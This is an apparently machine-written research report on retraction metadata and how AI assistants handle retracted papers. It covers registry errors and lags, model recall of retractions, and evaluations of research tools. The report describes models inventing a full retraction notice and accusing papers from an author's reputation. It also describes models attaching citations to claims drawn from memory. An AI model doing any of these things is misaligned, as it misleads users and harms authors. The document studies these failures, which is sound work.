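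The second problem persisted in August 2026. OpenAlex marked 19,001 (96%) of the same 19,803 notices as retracted research, including *Nature*'s 2023 notice retracting a claim of superconductivity near room temperature. Retraction Watch marked 70 and Europe PMC itself 64, so separating papers from notices is evidently feasible. The Tesseract Academy suspects that OpenAlex joins its data on the wrong identifier.

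Of 20,779 papers that Retraction Watch lists as retracted and OpenAlex also holds, OpenAlex failed to mark only 22 as retracted. This close agreement is to be expected, because OpenAlex gets its retraction data from Retraction Watch, according to the documentation of a reference-checking program, *Detect Retracted References in Documents and Bibliographies*.

These false marks also distort the Tesseract Academy's main result. The Academy found 137,243 documents marked as retracted in at least one of Crossref, Retraction Watch, OpenAlex and Europe PMC, and 26,407 of them, or 19%, marked in all four. The total includes 40,430 notices that OpenAlex marked by mistake. Without them the share rises to about 27%, and it would be higher if the comparison left out fields that Europe PMC doesn't cover.

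A different problem arises when a publisher posts the retraction notice under the paper's own DOI. A program then has no separate notice to fetch, and the text it retrieves could be the paper, the notice or a mixture. The Tesseract Academy found that about a quarter of Crossref's retraction entries point to the DOI of the record that contains them. The second entry in Crossref's printed example does this too, even though the paper and the notice there have different DOIs, so a program can't determine from such an entry alone whether the retracted paper is at that DOI.

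Misspellings are the least serious problem. Crossref's rules allow 12 values for the type of update, but on 16 August 2026 its index contained 34, including "retration", "retracion", the number 68818 and obvious test data, "this_is_some_update_23". One of the misspellings is attached to an Elsevier paper whose title begins with "RETRACTED". A person would understand that entry, but a program that filters for the correct spelling will miss it. Only 365 of 475,593 records (under 0.1%) had an invalid value, but Crossref evidently accepts such values without checking them.

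### What one registry misses and what a combined list wrongly flags

A developer whose assistant answers medical questions from leading journals has to decide which registry it should consult. *Comparing the performance of Retraction Watch Database, PubMed, and Web of Science* (Sebo and Sebo, 2025) compares the three registries on similar journals. Sebo and Sebo chose 131 journals with high citation rates in nine fields of medicine, all covered by both PubMed and Web of Science. On 15 December 2024 they searched for every retracted publication in these journals and found 878 in at least one of the three registries.

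| Registry consulted | Found, of 878 | Missed | Found in *Obstetrics & Gynecology*, of 47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraction Watch Database | 815 | 63 | 22 |
| PubMed | 758 | 120 | 42 |
| Web of Science | 734 | 144 | 15 |

If the developer picks Retraction Watch, the assistant misses 7% of the retracted publications, about half as many as with PubMed. The better choice depends on the subject, as the last column shows. Retraction Watch, the best registry overall, misses more than half in *Obstetrics & Gynecology*. PubMed also does poorly in some subjects, such as radiology, where it found 17 of 33.

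Of the 63 publications that Retraction Watch missed, 21 were research articles and 24 were guidelines from the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists. Doctors use guidelines to decide on treatment, and an AI assistant asked about treatment in pregnancy would probably rely on one over a single study. These 24 gaps could therefore do harm out of proportion to their number.

Combining the three lists and flagging any paper that appears on at least one catches all 878, but only because Sebo and Sebo counted the total that way, by including every paper found on any of the lists. The combined list would still miss a retracted paper that is absent from all three registries, which the total also leaves out.

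The combined list also includes the errors in each registry. Sebo and Sebo drew 33 entries at random from each registry and found that 2 of the 99 were not retracted publications. At an error rate of about 2%, the combined list would contain around 18 false marks if the same errors appear in all three registries, and up to 47 if each registry's errors are different. A sample of 99 is too small to be confident in either number. Combining these three registries still seems worthwhile, since adding PubMed and Web of Science to Retraction Watch gains up to 63 real retractions, many of them in documents that doctors rely on.

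Adding OpenAlex to the combined list would change the balance, because it would bring in nearly every notice it holds. The vinegar trial shows the harm this could do. The journal's notice, with the statisticians' report attached, is the best available explanation of why nobody should rely on the trial's result. If OpenAlex treats that notice like the others, an assistant that discards everything on the list will discard both the trial and the explanation. Someone who asks whether the trial still stands could then get an answer based on the 2025 meta-analysis, which includes it without a warning. In February 2024 the same assistant would also have refused to cite the PCR paper.

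A developer can avoid most of this by removing notices from the list before using it. Retraction Watch lists the DOIs of notices separately, and PubMed gives them their own label. The developer also needs to check each entry's type, so that a correction doesn't count as a retraction.

Flagging a paper only when two registries agree would be a poor alternative, because it would miss real retractions that only one registry has. It would also remove fewer errors than expected, since the registries copy from each other. Retraction Watch built its database partly from PubMed, Scopus and Web of Science, and now supplies both Crossref and OpenAlex. A single wrong entry in Retraction Watch could therefore appear in all three and seem confirmed.

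### Expressions of concern, corrections, preprints and works without DOIs

Nearly all of this research is about retractions. No study seems to measure what share of corrections or expressions of concern any registry holds. The available counts show only that such entries exist. *Linking citation and retraction data reveals the demographics of scientific retractions* used an August 2024 copy of the Retraction Watch Database with 55,237 entries, of which 50,457 were retractions. All other types, including corrections and expressions of concern, made up under 9%.

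Crossref must hold far more corrections than that, since it had 475,593 update records in August 2026 and marked only 78,907 documents as retracted. But nobody appears to have counted the corrections that publishers issued without registering, so the total doesn't show what share of corrections Crossref holds. If a paper in a leading medical journal has no retraction entry, that is reasonably good evidence that the journal hasn't retracted it. If the same registry lists no correction or expression of concern, that is much weaker evidence that none was issued, and there is no figure for how weak.

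A journal may retract an article while its preprint, the version posted online before peer review, stays up on another site. *Downstream Retraction of Preprinted Research in the Life and Medical Sciences* (2022), which Gary Price summarised for the library news site infoDOCKET, examined a set of such cases. The preprint servers clearly noted the retraction in 11 of them, and only one of the retracting journals acknowledged that a preprint existed. A program that finds either the preprint or the retraction may therefore have no link to the other.

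Authors can also withdraw a preprint that no journal has published. Besides the usual registries, the reference-checking program mentioned above uses a separate source for withdrawals from the preprint servers arXiv and bioRxiv. There seem to be no published figures on how completely any registry records these withdrawals.

Works without DOIs are the hardest to assess because most of the comparisons leave them out. Schneider and colleagues merged their lists by DOI, and the Tesseract Academy counted only DOIs. Of the 47,720 records marked as retracted that Hauschke and Nazarovets downloaded from OpenAlex in March 2024, 704 (about 1.5%) had no DOI. The true share is probably higher, because this count includes only works already marked as retracted, and works without DOIs are harder to link to a notice. PubMed gives every record its own identifier, which helps with older medical papers. For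 a retracted book chapter, report or conference paper with neither identifier, a program has to fall back on matching titles and names.

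## How long a change of status takes to arrive

Even a registry that eventually marks every retracted paper can't help someone who asks about a paper before it is marked. The delay between a flawed paper's publication and the first AI answer that accounts for the flaw has five stages.

| Stage | What ends it | Can better metadata shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Publication to discovery | Someone notices the flaw | No |
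| Discovery to notice | The publisher decides what to do and announces it | Hardly, though a registered expression of concern can warn readers in the meantime |
| Notice to registry | An entry links the notice to the paper | Yes |
| Registry to a search tool's copy | The tool fetches the new entry, or the new version of the paper | Yes, if the tool refreshes often or looks papers up live |
| Copy to answer | The system reads the status and the model takes account of it | Only if the system uses it |

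### From publication to notice

Researchers usually measure the first two stages together, because the dates of publication and retraction are on record but the date when someone first noticed the flaw often isn't. The newest figures come from studies of single fields or single reasons for retraction. In July 2026, *Retraction and correction of scientific articles due to conflicts of interest* reported a median of 948 days from publication to retraction for 748 retractions involving a conflict of interest. *Integrity in Radiation Oncology Research*, published in May, found a median of 1.6 years for 108 studies, with the slowest taking 17.3 years. In February, *Retractions in Rheumatology* reported a median of 18 months, with 31% of the papers taking more than three years.

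Publishers vary more than these medians suggest. Apart from IEEE and PLoS, the two extremes, Oppenlaender found a median of 189 days at ACM, and the medians for the other seven publishers ranged from 480 days at Hindawi to 940 at Wiley.

The reason for a retraction has no consistent effect on how long it takes. In *Analysis of Retractions in Nursing from Publications Between 2000 and 2024*, retractions for misconduct took 1.42 years on average and those for honest errors took 2.33. In rheumatology, misconduct cases took longer, with a median of 18 months compared with 13 for data errors. Bulk retractions explain much of the nursing result. Journals retracted 271 nursing papers in 2023, and 222 of them had appeared in 2022.

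*Retractions of publications on central nervous system tumors* (August 2026) found that, among 582 retracted papers on brain and spinal tumours, newer papers had shorter times to retraction. This does not show that journals are getting faster, because a paper from 2023 can only be in the sample if its journal retracted it within about three years, and slower retractions of papers from that year are still to come. The rheumatology figures suggest little change, with a median of 21 months in 2000–2009, 16 in 2010–2019 and 17 in 2020–2023.

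These lags also depend on accurate dates, and the wrong publication years that Sebo and Sebo found in Retraction Watch's data would distort them.

For some papers the two stages can be separated. The first published critique of the vinegar trial came about two months after the trial, and the retraction took another sixteen months. Better metadata would not have sped up the statisticians' work, but an expression of concern registered in the summer of 2024 could have reached AI systems more than a year before the retraction did. Without one, a status check during this period finds nothing wrong. Joëts and Mignon (2025), in *Slaying the Undead*, count papers "destined-for-retraction" as zombies because researchers go on citing them before any notice exists.

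### From notice to registry

Crossref's software can't mark a paper as retracted until the publisher deposits the retraction notice's record, which contains the link to the paper. Retraction Watch can find the retraction without that record, and Crossref updates the public file of Retraction Watch entries on working days.

No recent study seems to have timed this stage, but complaints on Crossref's forum show that it can last until an outsider steps in. In *[World Scientific Publishing] Retracted articles not followed by a Crossref record update*, the user gcabanac reported that the publisher had put "Retracted Article" in front of titles on its website without updating the Crossref records. Crossref's staff wrote to the publisher, which had updated the records by 30 May 2026. In June the same user reported a similar case in *[Inderscience] Retracted articles not followed by a Crossref record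 update*. This time Retraction Watch's database didn't list the retractions either, so it couldn't make up for the missing updates.

Wrong dates make the delay harder to measure. In *[Crossmark] Different semantics for updated date between 2 major publishers*, gcabanac compared two papers retracted in February 2026. Springer Nature had given Crossref the date of the retraction. Elsevier had given 15 April 2024, the day the paper came out, and later confirmed the mistake. Anyone calculating the time to retraction from Elsevier's entry would get zero days instead of about 22 months. A program that fetched only retractions dated since its last update would miss this one.

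The idea that retractions can take three years to reach PubMed comes from an older study by Decullier, Huot and Maisonneuve (2014), *What time-lag for a retraction search on PubMed?* They searched for retraction notices issued in 2008, starting in February 2011 and repeating the search every three months for 15 months. The count rose from 237 to 246 and stopped changing in November 2011, 35 months after the end of 2008.

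The three years apply only to the last few notices to arrive. About 96% were already there at the first search in 2011, so the study can't show how quickly they had arrived. Seven of the nine late notices had appeared online in 2008 but had a formal publication date in 2011, which probably prompted PubMed to index them again. The study is too old to show much about how fast PubMed works today.

### When a late record looks like a wrong one

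In 1998 and 1999 the journal *Contraception* published eight papers on Implanon, a contraceptive implant. Some of the data came from centres in Jakarta. In 2004 the journal printed a letter reporting that an audit there had found incorrect data. The investigators and Organon, the sponsoring company, had concluded that the results were invalid and that the publications should be retracted. PubMed marked the papers as retracted, but the journal issued no retraction notices and left the papers unmarked on its own site.

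Retraction Watch's *When PubMed got it right, Elsevier got it wrong* describes how the mismatch came to light. Alison Abritis, the site's research director, wrote to the journal in April 2024. In May 2025 an ethics specialist at Elsevier, the publisher, replied that PubMed had "wrongly picked up" the earlier letter as a retraction notice, and that the journal had delayed the retractions. The retraction notices appeared on 30 May 2025, more than twenty years after that letter. By then the eight papers had received 452 citations from other papers, 329 of them from 2005 onward.

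Elsevier and Retraction Watch judged the same marks by different standards. As a record of the journal's formal decisions, PubMed's entries were wrong until 30 May, because it hadn't made any. They became formally correct that day without anyone changing them. But they did match what the investigators had concluded, so an assistant that relied on them would have avoided the invalid data. A program comparing PubMed with the journal's site could not have determined which was at fault, because the mismatch would have been the same if PubMed had mislabelled eight sound papers.

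The same uncertainty affects current records. In a thread last active on 5 June 2026, a forum user named Guillaume reported 18 papers that were marked as retracted in Crossref's data but not on Elsevier's website. Crossref, which doesn't edit what publishers supply, asked Elsevier to correct the data, the website or both. The website may have been late to show the retractions, or the data may have been wrong.

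PubMed recorded 104 of the 108 retractions in the radiation oncology study. From a single count, we can't tell whether the other four records were delayed or would never be added.

Sometimes the error is clearly in the registry. In *Correcting a Retractiona Watch error*, a user of the reference manager Zotero describes a 2013 paper that its publisher accidentally republished in 2016. The publisher retracted the duplicate, but Retraction Watch apparently marked the original, and the warning appeared in the user's library. Fast updates spread an error like this as quickly as a real retraction, and the correction then has to reach every copy.

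### From the registry to a tool's own copy

Programs can also receive old data because the registry's own systems are running behind. Crossref's *Degraded service on REST API* (2026) reports that on 29 May 2026 updates to several API fields, including retractions from Retraction Watch, were late. Staff announced the problem at 12:12 UTC and a fix at 14:33. Pingoru's *Crossref Outage History* (2026), a log of Crossref's announcements, shows the incident open until 5 June, a little over seven days. Most of that time was monitoring after the fix, so the incident's length doesn't measure how late the retractions arrived. Neither source gives the delay for any particular entry.

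A month earlier, a different fault had stopped the indexing of all new records, which would have included newly registered retraction notices. Crossref's *REST API Indexing Stalled since April 29th. Impacts on downstream services* (2026) dates the stoppage from 29 April, and the API was indexing again by 4 May. Crossref's *Metadata Indexing Failure on the REST API* (2025) describes a similar failure that began on 12 September 2025. Staff were still resubmitting the missed records four days later.

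Faults like these can remain in other organisations' copies after the source is fixed. According to Pingoru's log, Crossref's downloadable snapshot for April 2026 lacked records from the last two days of the month, and a corrected version came out on 7 May. A company that had already downloaded the first version would lack those records until it downloaded another. In early July, requests for long lists sometimes returned only some of the matching records. A developer who tried to download every retraction on one of those days could have ended up with an incomplete list.

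Many tools store copies of papers as well as registry data. On 12 May 2025, a journal retracted a paper about the breast cancer drug tamoxifen. *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation*, from the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center's library, describes how three AI research assistants handled that paper. SciSpace supplied a PDF without a retraction notice, probably because it had saved the file before the retraction. When asked whether the paper had been retracted, its chat function answered that the paper didn't discuss this, which was true of the old file. Elicit had a newer PDF with a retraction stamp on every page, and Consensus linked to the publisher's live page. The test covered only one paper, so it doesn't show how common old copies are, but here whether a reader who opened the paper saw a warning depended on the age of the copy.

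Some publishers change an article under its existing DOI without issuing a separate notice. Crossref advises against this because readers can't tell how the new version differs from the one they downloaded. The practice also makes stored copies harder to keep current, since a tool that watches for new DOIs won't detect the change.

It is also not always possible to tell afterwards which copy of a document an answer came from. *ContextNest* (2026) notes that the basic RAG design has no version control and keeps no record of the document versions behind an answer, although builders can add both.

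### From the copy to the answer

Once the copy is up to date, whether an answer reflects the change depends on the model. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on texts in which some facts had changed. The search ranked the correct update first at every collection size, but on questions that required combining two facts, the model scored at least 64 points lower than it did with the full text in its context. According to the paper, the model's limited reasoning may partly explain the gap, and larger models may well do better.

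Some answers don't use the tool's copy of the paper. If the model answers from memory, a retraction after its training cutoff can't affect the answer until a newer model replaces the current one. If the search returns a Wikipedia article, the delay depends on how quickly Wikipedia's editors update it, and *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) found that problematic citations of retracted papers stay up for a median of 1,344 days.

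### A worked example

In this invented example, a journal retracts a paper on day 0, and the registry adds an entry on day 10. An AI assistant keeps its own copy of the registry and refreshes it every 30 days, on days 5, 35 and 65. It acts on every notice it finds there, so an answer is wrong only when it cites the paper as though it had not been retracted.

The refresh on day 5 happens before the registry has the right information, and the next one is on day 35. The assistant therefore gives wrong answers for 35 days, from day 0 to day 34, although the registry is correct for the last 25 of them.

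| Registry entry | How the assistant checks | Days with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Day 10 | Monthly copy | 0 to 34 |
| Day 0 | Monthly copy | 0 to 4 |
| Day 10 | Live lookup for each answer | 0 to 9 |
| Day 0 | Live lookup for each answer | None |
| Day 10 | Monthly copy, but the refresh on day 35 misses the entry | 0 to 64 |

With the monthly copy, registering the retraction ten days sooner shortens the period of wrong answers by 30 days, because the refresh on day 5 then includes the retraction. If the refreshes fell on days 12 and 42 instead, registering it sooner would make no difference, since the copy would first include it on day 12 either way. Averaged over all possible refresh days, faster registration shortens the period of wrong answers from about 25 days to about 15. Keeping the slower registry but switching to live lookups would shorten it to 10.

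Suppose the paper was retracted 18 months after publication, the median in rheumatology. The assistant could then have cited it for about 548 days before the retraction and 35 days after. Instant registration and live lookups would remove the 35 days, or 6% of the total.

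## What models know about retractions from training

When an assistant answers without a live lookup, it relies on what the model learned in training. A user who asks it whether a paper still stands is in effect using the model as a retraction registry. Model memory is unreliable for this, for reasons that better status records would do little to fix.

### Why memory makes a poor registry

Training text lacks the links that a registry provides between each notice and its paper. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy in language models, points out that developers train models on documents in no particular order and without metadata, and that a model often processes only one document at a time. A paper and its notice can appear far apart, connected only by a shared title or an author's name.

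A model can't have learned from training about a retraction issued after its training text ends. Even when the retraction came earlier, the paper's claims tend to appear in the text far more often than the retraction, and models learn facts largely through repetition. For example, the vinegar trial's result had spread through press coverage, summaries and a meta-analysis before its retraction, which added one notice and some later coverage.

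Gracia searched peS2o, the scientific part of a public collection of training text called Dolma, for the titles and years of 38,422 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022. It contained about 12,200 of them, roughly one in three, and in health and biology the share was nearly half. Gracia then checked 145 of these papers and found that for 115, or 79%, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction.

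The count is an estimate. The title matching failed its first check, with only 25 of 30 matches correct, so Gracia tested 150 more, found 145 correct and scaled the total down accordingly. An AI model did most of the reading. peS2o is also only one collection, and developers train models on news sites and blogs too, which give some retractions a lot of attention.

Adding the missing notices might not be enough. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained models on invented documents that opened with a warning that their content was false. When asked, the models easily identified the documents as untrustworthy. Training on them still made the models more likely to treat the false content as true, though the warnings weakened the effect. Experiments with invented facts are only indirect evidence about retracted papers. Still, the result suggests that developers should leave unreliable papers out of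 the training text rather than label them, although press coverage of those papers would remain in it.

Developers also can't easily correct a model afterwards, because it has no entry to edit as a registry does. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, tried to remove 141 claims that came from 91 retracted papers in Dolma. They wrote two sets of questions about the same claims, with different wording in each set. Then they trained small open models to make the known answers to one set less likely, while keeping answers to other questions intact. If this removed the claims themselves, scores should fall on both sets.

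With one common method, the accuracy of the model OLMo-3-7B fell from 88% to 45% on the questions used in the training, but only from 85% to 78% on the reworded ones. Training on the reworded questions instead had a wider effect, lowering accuracy from 85% to 44% on those questions and from 88% to 55% on the originals. A different method cut Llama 3 8B's scores sharply on both sets, to 33% and 13%, but also lowered its score on a general knowledge test from 65% to 51%. So the training either left much of the claim in place or also damaged other knowledge.

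### What models answer about well-known retracted papers

*Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model would mention a paper's status without being asked. The team chose 217 papers that had attracted a lot of media and online attention. Journals had retracted most of them, and the rest had corrections, expressions of concern or serious public criticism. In September 2024 the team asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to rate each paper's research quality 30 times from its title and abstract, using a British scale of one to four stars.

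None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a correction, and 73% of the papers averaged three stars ("internationally excellent") or more. The training cutoff explains very little of this, because only eight of the papers were first seriously criticized after it. But this doesn't prove that the model lacked the information, because the prompt didn't include a question about retractions, and a model may fail to use information it could state if asked.

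Two other records in the set mistakenly had a retraction notice in place of the abstract, and these averaged just over one star. The model may score papers lower when a retraction notice is in its context, but a notice would probably score badly anyway because it contains little research.

The team also extracted 61 claims from the retracted papers and asked the model ten times whether each was true. About two-thirds of the answers agreed at least partly, and only 1% called the claim false. The model endorsed the claim that *Acinonyx kurteni* is the earliest known cheetah. That species is known only from a single forged fossil, and the paper describing it was retracted in 2012. The model expressed doubt every time about five claims. Three of these concerned COVID-19, a topic on which it had either been trained on a lot of debate or received special safety training. The two-thirds figure is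 not an error rate, because a retracted paper's claim can be true and the team asked no matching questions about claims from sound papers.

In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) tested three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, without web access. Thelwall kept the 161 papers from the earlier set that journals had retracted before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training cutoffs. Each model received a paper's title and abstract and had to say whether the paper had been retracted, explain why, and quote the notice.

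| Model | Retracted papers identified, of 161 | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 29 (18%) | 82% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25 (16%) | 84% |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 19 (12%) | 88% |

Asking several models barely helps. All three correctly identified the same 14 papers and missed the same 125, so counting a "yes" from any of them would have caught only 36 papers, or 22%. By chance, all three would have correctly identified only about one paper in common, so the overlap shows that the correct answers came from something in the training text.

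Correct answers often came with wrong reasons. When asked about a paper on superconductivity near room temperature, Gemma gave data fabrication as a reason for the retraction. According to *Nature*'s notice, the paper misdescribed the materials, the measurements and the data processing. The rules set out earlier treat a fabricated study and a duplicate differently, so a model can't apply them if it has learned only that something was wrong with a paper.

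These figures may understate what the models had stored, because Thelwall prompted them to answer from each paper's "title and abstract". Many of the wrong answers included the explanation that the supplied text contained no sign of a retraction. The results apply only to models running offline. Products that search the web can check a paper's status, though none of the nine free AI tools in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* handled retracted papers consistently.

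### How often a model's "retracted" is correct

Thelwall also ran the test on 34,070 sound papers from eight journals published by MDPI. False accusations were rare, with 55 when the models received the full text and 28 when they received only the title and abstract. One model invented a complete retraction notice for a mathematics paper, with the wrong journal and a list of works that the paper had supposedly plagiarised.

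So few papers are retracted that a model can give more false "retracted" answers than correct ones even if it rarely mislabels a sound paper. The share of "retracted" answers that are correct depends on recall (the proportion of retracted papers the model identifies), the false-positive rate (the proportion of sound papers it calls retracted), and the prevalence of retraction among the papers it is asked about.

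share correct = (recall × prevalence) ÷ (recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

The best available figure for recall is GPT OSS's 18%, which comes from the test on titles and abstracts. On the same input, the three models together wrongly classed papers as retracted 28 times and answered "not retracted" 48,803 times. The false-positive rate is therefore 28 in 48,831 usable answers, or 0.057%. Thelwall doesn't divide the 28 by model. The total of 55 false positives comes from the full-text test, with 40 from GPT OSS, 15 from Gemma and none from DeepSeek, so it shouldn't be paired with the 18%. The denominator shouldn't be 34,070 either, because that is the number of papers rather than answers.

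Zhou, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Academic Integrity*, counted over 49,000 retracted papers among nearly 42 million published between 2000 and 2024 in journals covered by Web of Science, a rate of 11.8 per 10,000.

Out of 100,000 such papers, 118 would be retracted. The model would correctly identify 21 of them and wrongly label 57 other papers as retracted, so it would be right about 27% of the papers it labels retracted. This percentage varies a good deal by field and year, because Zhou and colleagues found very different rates across both.

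| Papers asked about | Retracted, per 100,000 | Correct accusations | False accusations | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fields, 2000–2024 | 118 | 21 | 57 | 27% |
| Physics | 35 | 6 | 57 | 10% |
| Electrical engineering and computer science | 340 | 61 | 57 | 52% |
| All fields, published in 2022 | 426 | 77 | 57 | 57% |

The 27% is probably too high. If GPT OSS made all 28 false accusations and gave a usable answer about every paper, its false-positive rate would be 0.08% and the share of its accusations that were correct would fall to 21%. Recall affects this share more. Thelwall chose famous retractions to give the models their best chance, but most retracted papers never make the news. If recall were 5%, which is a guess, only 9% of accusations would be correct. The false-positive rate is also uncertain because all the sound papers came from one publisher.

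A model's "not retracted" answer provides almost no information. A randomly chosen paper has about a 0.12% chance of having been retracted, and after a "not retracted" answer the chance is still about 0.10%. A "retracted" answer is far more informative, since it raises the chance to 27%. Readers need a lookup to tell which "retracted" answers are false, so they can't rely on Thelwall's suggestion that false ones can safely be ignored. A "retracted" answer from memory is a good reason to query a registry, but a system that discarded papers on that basis would throw out nearly three sound papers for every retracted one.

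### Chatbots asked to pick retracted papers from a list

False accusations were much more common in a test of 21 chatbots by Konradin Metze and colleagues, published in October 2025. According to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*, the researchers gave each chatbot a list of 132 papers and asked which had been retracted. Fifty were retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with more retractions than anyone else on the site's list. Another 50 were papers by Boldt that had not been retracted, and 32 were by other people called J. Boldt.

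On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly labeled almost 18% of Boldt's intact papers as retracted, along with about 4.5% of those by his namesakes. The gap suggests that the chatbots relied partly on the author's identity. Boldt's name is strongly associated with retraction, and a model that has learned that association but not which papers were retracted will tend to label any of his papers as retracted.

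The list was also an easier test than the general literature would be, since 38% of its entries were retracted. If a chatbot that finds half of all retracted papers and wrongly labels 4.5% of sound ones as retracted were used on the general literature, only about 1% of the papers it labeled as retracted would actually be retracted. This figure may be better for papers by authors with no such reputation, because sharing a name with Boldt probably led to some of the labels.

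Three months later the researchers retested seven of the chatbots with both the original prompt and a shorter one. The answers had changed, and chatbots now sometimes called a paper "worth double-checking" or "likely one of the retracted ones" instead of classifying it as retracted or not. Metze considers such answers useless in practice. They could still save work if the flagged papers were much more likely than the rest to have been retracted, but Retraction Watch gives no figures on that. A program can look up 132 papers by DOI in very little time, so someone who has to check every paper a chatbot hedges on might as well check the whole list.

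Retraction Watch names ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini among the 21 chatbots but doesn't report which ones could search the web. At least one probably could, since Thelwall and colleagues describe Copilot as part of a search engine. The results are therefore weaker evidence of what models remember from training than Thelwall's, where every model was offline, but they are closer to what an author would see after pasting a reference list into a chatbot before submitting a paper.

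### Predicting a retraction is a different task

A system that suspects a paper because of its author is making a prediction, even if the user asked for something else. Some researchers build systems explicitly to make such predictions. For *Pub-Guard-LLM*, Chen, Ayoobi and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 biomedical articles, about a quarter of them retracted. The model receives an article's title and abstract, plus ratings of the authors' citation records, their institutions and the journal, and returns a verdict with an explanation. It is intended to give editors an early warning before peer review.

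On five test sets the system reached an average F1 score of 76, against 67 for the best competing method. F1 combines recall with the share of accusations that are correct. Without the reputation ratings the score fell to 66.5, so much of the advantage comes from who wrote the paper and where it appeared. An audit found signs of bias against low-ranked journals in 46% of the cases tested. In one attempt to reduce the bias, giving the model related articles to compare removed most of it but lowered the score to 50.

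Retracted articles are again overrepresented in the test sets, making up 22% to 39% of them. The false-positive rate can't be calculated from an F1 score alone, but if recall and precision were both 76%, the system would wrongly flag about 11% of sound articles as retracted. Zhou and colleagues put the retraction rate in clinical and life sciences at 14.65 per 10,000. At that rate, only about one in a hundred flagged articles would actually be retracted.

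Even a much better predictor couldn't replace a lookup, because a retraction is a decision a publisher makes on a particular day. The vinegar trial's title, abstract and authors were the same on 22 September 2025 as on the 24th, so a predictor would give the same result on both days. It also couldn't detect that Planck's papers had been retracted by mistake, or that a sound study had been published twice. Pub-Guard-LLM doesn't distinguish between reasons for retraction, and Chen and colleagues warn that a predicted risk doesn't establish that a publication is unreliable or fraudulent.

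Prediction can offer an earlier warning. A predictor might have flagged the vinegar trial during the eighteen months before its retraction. An assistant could treat such a flag as a reason to look for published criticism, but it shouldn't report the flag as the paper's retraction status. The claim that a paper "has been retracted" is false if no journal has retracted it, and it could harm the paper's authors.

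General-purpose models seem to be worse at this than a specialised one. When Thelwall asked the three offline models whether the MDPI articles contained "clear errors" in their research methods, Gemma's answer was yes for about 97% or more of the articles in every journal, which is too many to help in deciding which papers to distrust. GPT OSS's share ranged from 58% to 95%. A manual check of 30 articles found two plausible errors.

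### Claims from memory with a citation attached

The models discussed so far had no documents to cite. With retrieval, a model can still write a claim it learned in training and then cite a retrieved paper for it. Checking that paper's status would not show the user where the claim came from.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, found a way to measure how often this happens. They gave a model a question and five retrieved passages, and picked out a value, such as a date, that appeared in both its answer and the passages. They then replaced that value with a false one everywhere in the passages, including titles, and asked the question again. A model that gives the false value is using the passages, while one that repeats the original must be using memory, because the passages no longer contain it.

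Across six small open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims came from memory, with Llama-3.1-8B having the highest rate. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the rate mostly rose with size, from 1.2% for the smallest model to 13.3% for the largest, with 14 billion parameters. The rate also depends on how implausible the false date is. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it was 4.6% when the date was moved by two to five years and 16.3% when it was moved by more than a century.

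Readers can't identify the claims from memory just by looking at the answer. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of them carried a citation, about the same share as claims from the passages. The cited passage now contradicted the claim from memory, so an automatic check for support should have caught it. But the standard kind of checking program did no better than chance at separating the two groups, even when Abbas and colleagues restricted it to the cited passage.

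The experiment used questions about general facts, not retracted papers, and nobody seems to have run it on the much larger models behind current assistants. Larger models may handle conflicts differently. In about a quarter of cases, the 14-billion-parameter model's answer gave the date in the passages but added that it looked wrong. The smaller models' answers almost never did this.

In the vinegar case, a model might recall from 2024 news coverage that people lost five to seven kilograms, and cite a sound review of vinegar that the search returned. The review's DOI would pass any status check, and the retracted trial would appear nowhere in the answer. If the review independently supports the figure, it doesn't matter where the model got it. Otherwise, only comparing the claim with the review's text could expose the problem.

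## How search and research assistants handle retracted papers

An assistant that searches the web or a database of papers can find a retraction issued after its model's training ended. In 2025, researchers, librarians and journalists tested whether such assistants find retractions and tell the user about them. Most of the tools presented at least some retracted papers as ordinary evidence. Failure rates differed widely between tests, partly because the testers asked different kinds of questions and defined failure differently.

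### Nine free tools and 15 retracted papers

The broadest test is *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, which Sebastian Labenbacher and colleagues at the Medical University of Graz published in May 2026. Between June and September 2025 they tested free versions of six general assistants (ChatGPT 4, ChatGPT 5, Claude, Gemini, Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot) and three tools made for searching and summarising research (SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus).

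The team took 15 papers from Retraction Watch's data, the ten most cited retracted papers and the five most recently retracted as of 23 May 2025. They included Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper on autism, an early trial of hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19, and the 2013 PREDIMED paper. For each one, the team asked every tool five questions:

1. Give an overview of publications on the paper's keywords.
2. Give relevant articles on the same topic.
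3. Summarise the paper, identified by title and authors.
4. Is the paper retracted?
5. Why is it retracted?

Two researchers marked each answer right or wrong. An overview was wrong if it included the retracted paper without a warning, and right if it left the paper out. An answer that called a paper "controversial" without stating that it was retracted also counted as wrong. A tool handled a paper correctly only if it got all five questions right. By this standard, a tool that answered each question correctly 85% of the time, with independent errors, would be fully correct on only 44% of papers.

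| Tool | Fully correct, of 15 papers | Unflagged in overviews, of 15 papers | Score changed when asked again, of 75 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 | 12 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 | 17 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 | 7 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 | 19 |

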